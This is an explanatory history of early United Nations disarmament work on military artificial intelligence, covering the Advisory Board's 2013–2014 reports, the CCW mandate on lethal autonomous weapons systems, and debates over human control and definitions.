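# Early United Nations disarmament work on military artificial intelligence and its influence on later debates

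## The United Nations bodies involved and the terms they use

Armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) for many jobs, from sorting surveillance footage and scheduling repairs to steering drones onto targets. In 2013, United Nations disarmament bodies began to consider how the technology would affect weapons and war. (The UN uses "disarmament" to cover agreed limits on weapons as well as their destruction.) Expert advice and research papers followed, and a workshop called "The Militarization of Artificial Intelligence" took place in New York in 2019. International summits, General Assembly resolutions and an attempt to write a treaty on autonomous weapons came later. It is unclear how much the early choices of words and venue shaped the later debates, because rivalry between the major powers and the spread of the weapons themselves could also explain much of what happened.

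"The UN" in this history refers to several bodies, which have different members and ways of deciding and sometimes take different positions, so claims about what the UN wants or has said usually need to name the body. In October 2026, 163 states in the General Assembly's First Committee backed a call to negotiate an instrument on autonomous weapons, according to Anews. In November, the members of a separate weapons convention met in Geneva and agreed only to two more years of talks. Secretary-General António Guterres had hoped for a binding deal within the year, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026). Stanciuc (2026) covered the Geneva meeting in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*, under a headline that attributed the delay in the rules to the "UN".

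### The General Assembly and its First Committee

Every UN member state has one vote in the General Assembly and a seat on its First Committee, which handles disarmament and international security. States submit draft resolutions to the committee, which votes on them and sends those that pass to the full Assembly for adoption. Under the United Nations' *Rules of procedure*, a committee decides by a majority of the members present and voting. Abstentions do not count, and a tie defeats the proposal. In the full Assembly, Article 18 of the United Nations Charter requires a two-thirds majority for "important questions", including recommendations on maintaining international peace and security, and a simple majority for other questions.

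The First Committee routinely puts texts to a vote, so one government cannot block a resolution by objecting. In the session that opened in September 2025, 49 of 63 texts went to a vote, and there were another 160 votes on single paragraphs (Ebo and Prizeman, 2026, *Revisiting consensus in multilateral disarmament negotiations*). The resolutions do not bind any state, including those that vote for them, because the Charter only allows the General Assembly to discuss these matters and make recommendations. Reaching Critical Will, a civil society group that monitors the committee, points out that resolutions can still set standards of behaviour.

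Earlier texts also influence later ones through their wording. Diplomats often treat phrases from an earlier consensus text as "agreed language" and reuse them without renegotiating them. Ebo and Prizeman add that diplomats are less likely to do this with wording from a text adopted by vote, and that governments sometimes come to oppose phrases they once accepted.

### The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons

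The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) is a 1980 treaty with 128 member states in November 2026, by Stanciuc's count. It restricts or bans weapons that cause needless suffering to soldiers or strike civilians indiscriminately; "conventional" means not nuclear, chemical or biological. The CCW is not subsidiary to the General Assembly, as Ebo and Prizeman note, and a General Assembly resolution cannot instruct the convention's member states, which meet in Geneva. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) nonetheless calls the convention's expert group "a United Nations body", which is fair shorthand because the UN services the meetings.

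The treaty has a general framework and a set of protocols, each on a particular kind of weapon. UNODA, the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs, lists five: on fragments that X-rays cannot detect, mines and booby traps, incendiary weapons, blinding lasers, and explosives left behind after a war. Any member may propose a new protocol. States join the protocols separately, so membership varies. In March 2025, UNODA's *High Contracting Parties and Signatories CCW* listed 111 states in the laser protocol and 99 in the one on explosive remnants. The laser protocol, adopted in 1995, is the encouraging precedent for people who want to regulate a technology early, because states banned the weapon before anyone had used it. Since 2017, a Group of Governmental Experts under the convention has discussed lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS), the diplomats' term for weapons that, once activated, select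 and attack targets without further human action.

CCW members decide by consensus, which means that a text passes only if no state formally objects. Any government can therefore block a text, though it may also let through one it dislikes. Ebo and Prizeman observe that in the Conference on Disarmament, another consensus body, governments can hide behind the one delegation that blocks a decision, so a lone objection may stand for several.

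The CCW's consensus rule has little written basis. The United Nations' *Draft Rules of Procedure of the Third Review Conference* (2006) never use the word "consensus". They refer delegates to Article 8 of the convention, under which states adopt a new protocol in the same manner as they adopted the convention. Disarmament Insight (2011), a blog on disarmament diplomacy, thinks this clearly means consensus, at least for new protocols. Rosert (2021) disagrees in *Majorities, Not Consensus*. She writes that the delegates of 1980 did not vote because they could not agree on how to vote, and that the UN Office of Legal Affairs advised in 1995 that this failure to decide set no rule for the future. She proposes that the members switch to two-thirds voting, which she treats as a procedural decision with a quorum of a majority of states.

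That last step seems weak, because a quorum sets how many states must be present but not how many must agree. Under the 2006 draft, changing the rules also requires a decision of the conference, which brings the question back to Article 8. Practice gives further reason for doubt. A United Nations paper for the second review conference contains a proposed statement by its president that the members had always proceeded by consensus and had never taken a decision by vote.

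Consensus has helped to keep militarily significant states in the negotiations, but it has also driven some of the more ambitious projects elsewhere. Objectors in the CCW blocked bans on anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions, so supporters negotiated both treaties outside the UN, in 1997 and 2008. Rosert sees a drawback in leaving, because opponents tend to adjust their positions gradually if they keep hearing the case for a norm, and they hear it less once its supporters have left. Majority voting within the UN has a similar drawback. In 2017 a UN conference adopted a treaty banning nuclear weapons with 122 votes in favour, but none of the five states that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises as nuclear powers took part.

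### The office, the institute and the board

Member states take the decisions in the Assembly and the CCW. The UN also has disarmament bodies that advise, research and organise but cannot commit a state to anything.

UNODA belongs to the UN Secretariat, the organisation's permanent staff under the Secretary-General. Its forerunner dates from 1982, and the office took its present name in 2007. It supports the Assembly, the First Committee and other disarmament forums, and informs governments and the public. It also publishes work by outsiders without endorsing it. The series that carries Ebo and Prizeman's study includes a notice that the views of civil society authors do not necessarily reflect those of the UN or its member states.

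The UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) is a research body in Geneva. It began in 1980, after a proposal by the President of France, and the General Assembly made it autonomous two years later, according to the United Nations (1991). UNIDIR's *Report of the Director of the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research* (2025) lists 71 staff and a budget that is 95 per cent voluntary funding, with money from all five permanent members of the Security Council and 41 other donors. The institute says this arrangement makes it agile. Presumably the arrangement also makes its choice of subjects depend partly on what donors will pay for. UNIDIR's papers are research findings, and neither UNODA nor any government has to accept them. UNRIC, a UN regional information centre, has confused the two bodies' names, calling UNIDIR the "United Nations Institute for Disarmament Affairs".

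The Secretary-General's Advisory Board on Disarmament Matters has fifteen members. The Secretary-General chooses them from all regions for their knowledge and experience, and recent members include ambassadors, professors and heads of think tanks. According to UNODA's *Advisory Board on Disarmament Matters*, the Board meets twice a year, alternating between New York and Geneva, and its chair then gives the Secretary-General a private report. Outsiders mostly learn the Board's views from the Secretary-General's own reports to the Assembly on its activities.

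The Board's members also serve as UNIDIR's trustees. They review the institute's work plan and budget, and its director is an ex officio member of the Board. UNIDIR is therefore an obvious candidate to do the work when the Board recommends more research on a subject. The UN designed the arrangement this way, and it is not improper, but it means that Board advice and UNIDIR research on the same theme are not wholly independent signs of concern.

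### The law that already applies

International humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, covers attacks with any weapon, including those that use AI. Its rule of distinction requires attackers to distinguish combatants from civilians and military objects from civilian ones, and to target only combatants and military objects. The rule of proportionality prohibits an attack on a lawful target if the expected incidental harm to civilians is excessive in relation to the concrete military advantage expected. The rule of precaution covers how an attacker prepares and carries out a strike, including verifying the target, choosing a less dangerous munition, or calling off the attack when the facts change.

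Under the principle of distinction, a commander may treat an ammunition truck parked beside a market as a target. Proportionality determines whether the commander may strike at noon, when the market is full. Waiting until nightfall, if the truck is likely to stay there, is a precaution.

Such judgements depend on circumstances, so AI both worries and interests lawyers. UNRIC warns that software working from biased or incomplete data could misidentify people and so undermine distinction. It also reports UNIDIR's view that AI tools could help commanders build proportionality into their planning and reduce civilian harm. According to Anews, governments mainly disagree about whether existing law is adequate for autonomous weapons or whether states need new binding obligations.

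Another duty applies before a weapon is used. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, requires a member state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. Suppose an air force wants a drone that circles an area and dives on any radar transmitting at certain frequencies. Its lawyers would ask whether the drone can distinguish a missile battery's radar from a civilian airport's. If it cannot, they might approve it for use against warships on the open sea but prohibit it near cities. Each state reviews its own weapons and need not publish the result. The United States has not ratified the protocol and reviews its weapons under national policy instead.

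### AI, autonomy and the military

UNODA's *Artificial intelligence in the military domain* acknowledges that AI has no universally agreed definition. The office's working description covers systems that can learn, solve problems, make predictions and decisions, and perform tasks that people think require human-like intelligence. Autonomy in a weapon is a different property. Human Rights Watch defines autonomous weapons as systems that select and engage targets based on sensor processing rather than human input. The person who activates one may not know exactly what it will hit, when or where.

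A weapon can have this kind of autonomy without AI. Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that the US Navy has mounted on ships since about 1980, can detect an incoming missile and open fire without a further order. The original version applied programmed criteria, such as an object's speed and heading, and did not use machine learning. An army's translation program, by contrast, may run on a very advanced AI model but is not a weapon. A remotely piloted drone may leave every targeting decision to its operator, however advanced its flight software is.

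Some engineers would call Phalanx automated rather than autonomous. They use "automated" for a machine that gives a fixed response to a set trigger, and "autonomous" for one that has some latitude in situations its designers did not spell out. The line between the two is blurry, and Phalanx counts as autonomous if the only test is whether the machine picks and attacks the target. This matters to negotiators because a ban in those terms could cover defences that navies have relied on for decades. A definition that required AI, however, would exclude a simple machine that attacks people unprompted. AI can also make a weapon's behaviour harder to predict or explain. These difficulties explain the attention to the human's role, both in descriptions of people as "in", "on" or "out of" the loop and in calls for "meaningful human control", which means substantive rather than nominal control over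 the use of force.

Militarisation of AI means its spread through armed forces in any role, including the translation program and the uses UNRIC lists in predictive maintenance, training and medical diagnosis. Weaponisation is narrower and means building AI into weapons. Decision-support systems, software that informs or recommends a military decision which a human then takes, are harder to classify. Some already recommend strikes. A treaty confined to autonomous weapons might well not cover such software because it fires nothing, although its output may do more to determine who dies than a missile's guidance system does. Since 2024 the General Assembly has used the phrase "AI in the military domain", which covers all these uses and sounds less critical than "militarisation".

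### Framing

Choosing among such words is part of what social scientists call framing. Robert Entman, a scholar of political communication, gave the standard definition in his 1993 article *Framing*. To frame a situation is to emphasise some parts of it and leave out others, in a way that favours a particular definition of the problem, explanation of its causes, moral judgement and remedy.

Framing in the UN's work on military AI consists of choosing a name, a concern, a forum and a remedy. Diplomatic framing includes a forum because whoever brings a problem to governments usually also proposes where they should deal with it. A campaigner who speaks of "killer robots" will probably stress civilian deaths, favour a treaty conference and ask for a ban. A defence official might call the same drone an "emerging technology", worry about accidents between rival forces, prefer talks among the major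 powers and suggest that they exchange information voluntarily.

The choice of forum can determine whether a text is adopted, because a text that fails under one decision rule may pass under another. In March 2013, Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked the Arms Trade Treaty at a conference that required consensus. Ebo and Prizeman recount that the General Assembly adopted it on 2 April by 154 votes to 3.

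Showing that a frame had influence is harder than finding it. Entman located frames in the communicator, the text, the receiver and the surrounding culture, and the frames in these four places may differ. A phrase in a 2013 UN paper is good evidence of the paper's intended emphasis. To argue that it influenced negotiators ten years later, a historian would need evidence from the negotiators, such as borrowed wording, citations or a proposal they would have been unlikely to reach on their own.

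## The Advisory Board on Disarmament Matters, 2013 and 2014

Secretary-General Ban Ki-moon asked his Advisory Board to discuss emerging technologies in 2013, and the Board continued the discussion in 2014. In its first report, the Board advised him to warn governments about autonomous weapons, commission a study, and encourage talks in a forum such as the CCW. The Board could draw on UN experts' 1990 forecast of military uses of AI. By the spring of 2013, human rights investigators, campaigners and the US Department of Defense had also each described autonomous weapons in their own terms.

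### Forerunners, 1990 to 2013

In 1988 India sponsored a General Assembly resolution that asked the Secretary-General to follow scientific developments with possible military uses. The Assembly adopted it by 129 votes to 7, with 14 abstentions, according to UNODA. The resulting study, the United Nations' *Les progrès scientifiques et techniques et leurs incidences sur la sécurité internationale* (1990), covers nuclear, space, materials, information and biological technology. Its pages on computing draw on contributions from Steven Squires of DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, and Janet Aisbett, a researcher at an Australian electronics laboratory. They expected extremely accurate weapons, especially anti-tank systems, that would find and track targets by themselves. They thought AI might spread to military systems and, combined with robotics, reduce the number of soldiers needed at the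 front. They also expected automated systems with some capacity for reasoning to help people make decisions.

This was a good forecast, since it includes early versions of both autonomous weapons and decision-support systems. But the experts did not ask in those pages whether a human should have to approve an attack. The Secretary-General instead reported a fear that technology would improve the quality of weapons just as governments were cutting their number at the end of the Cold War. He also thought no one could freeze innovation to keep it out of military hands. States took note of the study in the UN General Assembly's *Scientific and technological developments and their impact on international security* (1990) and agreed that the UN could help the world follow technological change. The item stayed on the First Committee's agenda, but UNODA records no resolution on it between 2006 and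 2017, so the Assembly was not pursuing the subject when the Board took it up.

Human control entered the UN's discussions through human rights work. Philip Alston, then the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions (an independent expert who investigates unlawful killings), wrote about robotic weapons in an August 2010 UN report. He reported that the US had fewer than 50 unmanned aircraft in 2000 and more than 6,000 in 2008. In most armed systems a human still chose the target and fired, which soldiers called having a "man in the loop". Alston expected people to move "on the loop", where they would only monitor the machine, and he doubted that they could monitor it well. He cited research in which operators' performance fell by half on average when they controlled even two unmanned aircraft at once.

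Alston also noticed that people used the word "autonomous" in incompatible ways. Some meant a machine capable of moral reasoning, and others meant one that could take off and land without a pilot. He asked the Secretary-General to convene soldiers, lawyers, philosophers and engineers to advise on safety standards, testing and recording devices that would allow investigators to reconstruct an unlawful killing. He also wanted the group to consider whether lethal force should ever be fully automated. He complained that human rights and humanitarian organisations had left the dangers "almost entirely unexamined". Two years later, *Losing Humanity* (2012), by Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic, quoted this complaint in its opening pages.

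*Losing Humanity* argued for a treaty banning the development, production and use of fully autonomous weapons. Some experts then expected such weapons within 20 to 30 years. Its central argument was that telling a frightened civilian from an attacker requires an understanding of human intentions that a robot would lack. Human Rights Watch and the clinic also asked roboticists to adopt a professional code of conduct.

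Two days after its publication, the US Department of Defense issued its own rules, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), usually known as Directive 3000.09. The interval is too short for one to have led to the other. The directive's stated purpose was to reduce the chance of failures that could lead to "unintended engagements", meaning attacks on the wrong target. Wittes (2012), in *Pentagon Directive on "Autonomy in Weapon Systems"*, reproduced its main requirement, that designers leave a weapon's users "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2012 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2013) described the directive as the first national policy on such weapons. The department revised it in January 2023, though not radically, in the view of Human Rights Watch (2023).

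In April 2013 a coalition of organisations launched the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots. The following month Christof Heyns, Alston's successor as special rapporteur, presented the UN Human Rights Council with a report on what he called "lethal autonomous robotics". He raised many objections to the technology and asked governments to adopt national moratoria, as Human Rights Watch's *Shaking the Foundations* recounts. He also wanted a high-level panel of experts. When the Board held its decisive session in June, it could therefore choose among an expert group, a ban, a moratorium and the American approach of internal military rules.

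### The sessions of 2013

The Board had two subjects that year, nuclear-weapon-free zones and the "disarmament and security implications of emerging technologies". Several members had been asking for some time to look beyond nuclear and conventional weapons. They thought the Board was suited to discussing new technologies because its members serve in a personal capacity and do not speak for governments.

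The first session, held in New York from 27 February to 1 March, went badly, according to the United Nations' *Work of the Advisory Board on Disarmament Matters* (2013). Michael Spies of UNODA and Yousaf Butt, a scientist at a non-proliferation research centre in California, briefed the members. Most of the discussion that followed was about drones. Members had no clear definition of a drone, and some found "emerging technologies" too broad a subject to discuss without further guidance. They disagreed about whether to concentrate on drones already in use or on autonomous aircraft that might come later, and about whether a drone really differed from a piloted aircraft. Some wanted a UN study of the humanitarian effects of armed drones, while others were wary of a disarmament board discussing human rights.

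Two ideas from this session became important later. One was that the problem with drones was states using them against other countries and people on foreign soil, which was not an arms control issue. The other was that governments should prohibit a technology before anyone developed it for military purposes. Members cited blinding lasers and weapons in outer space as precedents. Outer space is a limited precedent, because the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 prohibits nuclear weapons and other weapons of mass destruction in orbit but not conventional weapons.

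The Board set up a subgroup to work between sessions and find a focus. Fred Tanner, a Swiss ambassador who directed the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, moderated it. When the Board met again in Geneva from 26 to 28 June, Nils Melzer, a lawyer at Tanner's centre, spoke about the legal implications of "drones and autonomous weapons". Kathleen Lawand of the International Committee of the Red Cross and Maya Brehm, for the new campaign, also briefed the Board. Between February and June, the Board separated drones from autonomous weapons, though the published account does not identify who proposed which ideas.

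The campaign's influence on the result is hard to establish. Brehm spoke on 28 June, the last day, when members may already have settled their recommendations. They did borrow some vocabulary from Heyns and the campaigners, giving "lethal autonomous robotics, LARs, or killer robots" in one passage as other names for fully autonomous weapon systems.

### In, on and out of the loop

The Board sorted weapons by the part a human plays in operating them:

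- In a **human-in-the-loop** system, a human is in control, though the machine can carry out delegated tasks independently.
- A **human-on-the-loop** system can conduct the targeting process by itself, but an operator supervises it in real time and can override it.
- A **human-out-of-the-loop** system can search for, identify, select and attack targets without human control.

These definitions are close to those in *Losing Humanity*, but the one for in-the-loop weapons is less precise. Human Rights Watch had described such a weapon as one that delivers force only on a human command. The Board's phrase "tasks delegated" leaves open whether firing could be one of those tasks.

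The Board wrote that on-the-loop systems "theoretically" remain under supervision, which suggests that its members had doubts. An operator with two seconds to veto a shot, or with a dozen aircraft to watch, may supervise in name only. Human Rights Watch had addressed this by counting a weapon as fully autonomous if the supervision was too limited to matter. It cited Jeffrey Thurnher, a US Army lawyer who supported such weapons but warned against an operator who was "merely a rubber stamp". The Board set no such threshold, and the concerns it raised were mainly about "fully autonomous" systems. A government could therefore read the report as excluding weapons with a nominal supervisor from those concerns.

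The categories also describe how people operate a machine at least as much as the machine itself. Alston had reported on the SGR-1, a sentry gun that South Korea began testing in 2010 in the demilitarised zone along its border with North Korea. Its sensors detect intruders and alert soldiers in a command centre, who decide whether to fire. According to press accounts that Alston cited, the gun could also fire on its own. When soldiers decide on each shot, the gun is an in-the-loop weapon. It would be on the loop if it fired unless they cancelled, and out of the loop if they switched it to automatic and left the room, but an inspector looking at the gun from outside could not tell which category applied.

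### Misused weapons and badly designed weapons

The 2013 report distinguishes armed drones from autonomous weapons. Members agreed that human operators controlled existing armed drones remotely in real time, and that these drones were "not inherently indiscriminate". In their view, the objections to drones concerned how governments used them, so the answer was to apply and respect existing law. The Board thought that future fully autonomous weapons might not be able to comply with the law, that their design might have flaws "that could require disarmament action", and that there could be ethical limits to letting a robot decide whether a person lives or dies.

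A similar distinction is well established in the law of armed conflict. A commander who fires an accurate missile at a wedding party misuses a lawful weapon. The balloon bombs that Japan released towards North America in 1944 and 1945 drifted with the wind, so nobody could have aimed them at a military target. Better orders could prevent the missile strike, but they could not make the balloon bombs accurate. A disarmament body can sensibly use this distinction to decide which issues to take up, because a ban on drones would not stop a government from sending a piloted aircraft on the same mission.

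Steve Goose of Human Rights Watch had applied the distinction to robots seven months before the Board did. He wrote in a Human Rights Watch (2012) article that drones were not part of the call for a ban, because the key issue with them was not "the nature of the weapon". Heyns also kept the subjects apart in a separate United Nations report on drones later in 2013, placing autonomous systems "on the horizon" and drones in "the realm of the known".

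It was also politically convenient. The United States was the main user of armed drones, and any discussion of them soon turned to its killings in Pakistan and elsewhere. Because no government admitted to having the other weapons, members could discuss them without accusing anyone. The Board did not give this as a reason, but the argument at its first session over whether to study armed drones makes it plausible.

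The distinction works well for sorting legal questions but much less well for sorting weapons. Brehm had told the members that drones might one day become able to make decisions for themselves. According to Brehm (2013), in *Presentation to the UN Secretary-General’s Advisory Board on Disarmament Matters*, some weapons in service could already attack in fully autonomous mode, though states had so far kept a person involved. If new software or a switch can move a drone from one category to the other, a government cannot deal with the two categories separately for long.

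Israel's Harpy, in production since the 1990s, circles an area until it detects a radar and then dives on it without an operator's approval. Alston had mistakenly listed the Harpy among drones with a human in the loop, and the Board's statement that all existing armed drones were under remote control also fails to account for it. Perhaps the members considered the Harpy a missile, in which case the accuracy of their statement depended on definitions they did not have.

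The Board also drew too sharp a line between use and design. The safety of an autonomous weapon depends heavily on where a commander uses it, so lawyers might approve a radar-hunting drone only for the open sea. The design of a drone affects how governments use it. An aircraft that can wait for hours over a village without endangering a pilot makes some attacks easier to order. Members had worried in February that drones were lowering the threshold for military action and might start an arms race, and both problems could arise even if every operator obeyed the law.

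Another problem is that the two groups leave out software that helps select targets. Suppose that software compiles a list of suspects and a human operator then kills them with a remotely controlled drone. Because the operator is in the loop and the drone is an existing weapon, any difficulty would, by the Board's reasoning, be one of applying the law, even though the software may have made the most important choice. The 1990 study had foreseen automated aids to decisions, but the Board did not discuss them in 2013, and neither of its reports used the term "artificial intelligence".

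### The recommendations of 2013

The Board asked the Secretary-General to address the issue from the perspectives of humanitarian law, human rights and disarmament. It wanted him to stress the possible dangers of weapons "whose course of action is determined by machine algorithms", encourage governments to be more open about them, and mention the value of emerging technologies for peace and security. The phrase about algorithms is much broader than "fully autonomous weapons". Read literally, it covers the Phalanx gun and many guided missiles. It may have appealed to members because it did not require them to decide where autonomy begins.

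A "comprehensive study" of the technology and of the legal and ethical limits to developing, spreading and using it came next, with UNIDIR among the contributors. UNIDIR was in serious financial trouble. Its journal, *Disarmament Forum*, had ceased in 2012 for lack of money, and the UN's regular subsidy no longer covered even the director's costs. The Board had good reason to want UNIDIR's expertise, but its members were also the institute's trustees and had to keep it running.

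The Board recommended that the Secretary-General promote talks once the study had improved everyone's understanding, either in an existing forum such as the CCW or in a new "structured intergovernmental dialogue" within the UN. It called for a "consensus-oriented" approach that would include industry, researchers and civil society and could lead to "a code of conduct, a road map or other tools". The Board did not recommend a ban or a moratorium, though its members mentioned the possible need for disarmament measures and noted that a forum like the CCW could legislate if necessary.

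This plan was somewhat at odds with the reasoning behind it. The Board wrote that the world had a "rare opportunity" to act preventively and that the speed of the technology required prompt action. Yet it proposed a study, then a dialogue, and then perhaps a voluntary code, while the campaigners thought it was time for a treaty.

The board's membership may help to explain its caution. Three of the fifteen members were serving officials of major military powers: Wu Haitao, China's ambassador for disarmament; Vladimir Yermakov, a deputy director in the Russian foreign ministry; and Anita Friedt, a senior arms control official in the US State Department. All three attended both sessions. The chair, Desmond Bowen, was a former policy director of the British Ministry of Defence. Members served as individuals, so the report is not evidence of what China, Russia or the United States had accepted.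 Still, officials are unlikely to agree to advice that would embarrass their employers, and the phrase "code of conduct" would probably have troubled none of them. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots reported in *Advising the UN Secretary-General* that several members favoured a ban, but it did not know whether the others agreed.

### What the Secretary-General and states did

Ban followed the recommendation to speak up. In November 2013, in a report on the protection of civilians, he questioned whether autonomous weapons could comply with the law and whether delegating lethal decisions to them was morally acceptable. The same month he sent a message urging CCW members to examine the weapons' possible humanitarian impact. The members agreed to hold an informal meeting of experts in May 2014.

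Speaking to the Board in March 2014, Ban described the study as the most important recommendation of the previous year and added, "I took your advice." However, the next sentence in the United Nations' *Secretary-General Tells Advisory Board on Disarmament It Has Two Pressing Issues* is about his message to the CCW, and he did not mention commissioning any study. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots wrote that month that nobody knew whether one would follow, now that states had agreed to talks. UNIDIR began a project on autonomous weapons in 2014 that met part of the need, but the Board did not describe it as the study it had requested. States were meant to have a common body of research to work from before they started talks, but the talks began first.

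Angela Kane, the head of UNODA, gave the Board generous credit for the move to the CCW. In March 2014 she thanked it for its "big impact" and called the recommendation "a good and well-timed idea". She was addressing her own organisation's advisers, so her praise may have been partly courtesy. Brehm had told the members in June 2013 that several states had already proposed the CCW during the Human Rights Council's debate the month before, so the Board was supporting an idea that governments were already discussing. Its endorsement may have made the choice look more respectable, and it gave Ban a reason to press for the CCW, but the talks could well have started without it.

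### The 2014 report

In 2014 the Board, now under the Hungarian ambassador István Gyarmati, considered a wider range of subjects. The United Nations' *Work of the Advisory Board on Disarmament Matters* (2014) covers synthetic biology, the blurring line between chemical and biological weapons, cybersecurity and outer space. Members stressed that no single technology had dominated their discussion, whereas the previous year's session had focused largely on drones. They were careful not to duplicate the work of a group of governmental experts already dealing with cybersecurity.

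The Board's report has a paragraph on autonomous weapons, in which the Board welcomed the CCW talks and urged states to take "important first steps such as definitions before moving forward". The report wrongly dates the first talks to March 2014. They took place from 13 to 16 May, between the Board's two sessions, and Ban had told the members in March that the meeting was still to come.

A definition decides which existing weapons a rule would cover, so governments have good reason to fight over it. In a forum that works by consensus, a state that wants no rule can keep that argument going. This makes it risky to start with definitions, even though doing so sounds prudent and Alston had made a similar point in 2010. In July, Brehm (2014) suggested in *Presentation to the UN Secretary-General’s Advisory Board on Disarmament Matters* that states could instead start by examining the limits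 of time, place and effect within which they already let mines and certain missiles act alone, and work out from there when human control stops being meaningful.

Kane had made a related point to the Board two days earlier. She reported a "widespread view" that weapons able to select and attack targets by themselves "must be subject to meaningful human control", according to the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *UN disarmament chief weighs in* (2014). Brehm had already told the members in June 2013 that meaningful human control meant a person actively thinking about each individual attack, with enough time to consider the target and the likely effects. The Board did not adopt the phrase in either report. The campaign briefed the Board at three consecutive sessions but did not persuade it to recommend a ban or to make human control its central idea.

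In 2014 the Board made four recommendations on emerging technologies, none of them specifically about autonomous weapons. It asked for a study of armed drones that would consider oversight of strikes outside active battlefields, and greater openness about targeted strikes as a confidence-building measure (a voluntary step to reduce suspicion between states). It suggested including other emerging technologies in the study, and asked international and regional organisations to discuss them more. Finally, it wanted states to behave responsibly and adopt transparency and confidence-building measures, "given the absence of international regulation in that field". That phrase is too strong, because a year earlier the Board had emphasised that humanitarian law applied to new weapons and that states had a duty to review them.

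Commentators paid as much attention to the drones as to the robots. Just Security, a law and security website, introduced the report with its proposals on the transparency of drone strikes. On the Board's recommendation, UNODA published a study of armed drones in 2015. Drones were thus back on the disarmament agenda a year after the Board had classed them as mainly a matter of applying existing law. The proposed remedies, openness and accountability, still concerned how governments used drones.

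## The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, 2013 to 2019

In June 2013 the Advisory Board warned about any weapon whose course of action depends on machine algorithms. That November, CCW members agreed to discuss a narrower subject, "emerging technologies in the area of lethal autonomous weapons systems", which is still the title of their expert group. By the end of 2019 the members had produced eleven guiding principles, but had not defined the weapons or decided whether to regulate them.

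### How the subject reached the agenda

Twenty states spoke when Christof Heyns presented his report to the Human Rights Council on 30 May 2013. Brazil, France, Pakistan, Switzerland, the United Kingdom and the United States were among those that wanted the CCW to take up the subject, according to *Report on Activities* (2014) by Wareham, the coordinator of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots. In October, sixteen states supported the idea in the First Committee. Jean-Hugues Simon-Michel, the French ambassador who would chair the CCW's annual meeting, then proposed a mandate, and the members adopted it on 15 November.

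The mandate was probably easy to accept because it did not commit states to anything. It provided for four days of informal discussion in May 2014. The chair would report on the discussion "under his own responsibility", so delegations would not have to agree on a summary.

### What the mandate lets in and leaves out

UNODA's *2014 Meeting of Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* reproduces the text. It gave the members "emerging technologies in the area of lethal autonomous weapons systems" as their subject, and its closing phrase tied the discussion to the convention's "objectives and purposes".

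Governments argued most about the word "emerging" in the mandate. Cuba asked the chair to delete the reference to emerging technologies, and Israel and the United States refused, as Gandenberger recounts in *CCW adopts mandate to discuss killer robots* (2013). China then proposed adding "existing" beside "emerging", also without success. With that addition, the mandate would plainly have covered guns like Phalanx and missiles already in service. Because it was left out, a government can maintain that its present arsenal is not under discussion. Delegations were still divided in April 2018, when some held that existing weapons were not the subject and others that the weapons in question already existed, according to the United Nations' *Chair's summary of the discussion* (2018). A weapon that was emerging in 2014 may also be in service five years later, and its owner could then argue that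 the mandate no longer covers it.

The phrase "technologies in the area of" is loose enough that delegations can discuss sensors, image recognition and machine learning without first agreeing on what an autonomous weapon is or whether anyone has one.

The word "lethal" is narrower than the humanitarian law that the CCW builds on, which protects people from injury as well as death and also protects homes and hospitals. An autonomous weapon that maims people or wrecks a waterworks can break that law without killing anyone. Read literally, the word would have kept blinding lasers, which the CCW bans, off the agenda. Some delegations nevertheless considered lethality essential because the mandate mentions it. The group compromised in the United Nations' *Report of the 2018 session of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2018) by stating that the word does not prejudice the application of all the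 rules on the conduct of hostilities. A year later, some delegations argued that lethality was not central to the work.

The term "weapons systems" covers launchers, sensors and control software as well as munitions. It excludes most military uses of AI, including logistics, intelligence analysis and planning. Many delegations wanted to focus more narrowly on a weapon's "critical functions" of selecting and attacking targets. Under that approach, a missile that steers itself to a point chosen by its crew would raise no special difficulty.

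India asked for the closing phrase about the convention's objectives and purposes. The phrase ties the discussion to a treaty on conventional weapons in armed conflict, which makes it hard to bring in policing, border control or nuclear weapons. India may not have wanted the discussion to be quite so narrow. In October 2014 it told the First Committee that states should also assess what the spread of these weapons would do to international security.

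### The informal meetings, 2014 to 2016

About 86 governments attended the first meeting, from 13 to 16 May 2014. UNODA staff called the turnout a record for the convention. Michael Møller, the acting head of the UN's Geneva office, told them there could be "no better forum" and urged them to act before the weapons arrived. Cuba, Ecuador, Egypt, the Holy See and Pakistan called for a ban. No state said it was developing fully autonomous weapons, though the Czech Republic and Israel each gave reasons such systems might be desirable.

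Outside experts introduced the technical, ethical, legal and military questions. In one session the roboticist Ronald Arkin debated Noel Sharkey, a fellow roboticist and longstanding opponent. Arkin called humans "the weakest point in the kill chain" and thought that well-designed machines could spare civilians whom frightened or angry soldiers would kill. He opposed a ban as premature but supported a moratorium until states had agreed on definitions.

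States were not close to agreeing on a definition of autonomous weapons. For France, autonomy implied a lack of human supervision, unpredictable actions and an ability to adapt to a changing environment. Norway described weapons that search for, identify and attack targets "without any meaningful human control". Israel's radar-hunting Harpy would probably not fit the French description, because it does not adapt, but it might well fit the Norwegian one. France and the United States both thought it too early to write a formal definition, according to SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm. Most of the states that spoke stressed the importance of meaningful human control, but they had not settled what it required.

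Members renewed the mandate for April 2015 in the same words, as Reaching Critical Will reported. For the third meeting, in April 2016, they also allowed participants to agree on recommendations by consensus. The participants proposed a formal Group of Governmental Experts, which UNA-UK, a British association that supports the UN, expected to meet for six weeks over 2017 and 2018. A conference in December 2016 created the group but gave it only ten days for 2017, according to the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2017). The group met for just five days that year, from 13 to 17 November, because unpaid dues had forced the cancellation of a session in August. Another ten days in 2018 brought the total to 15, half of what UNA-UK had expected.

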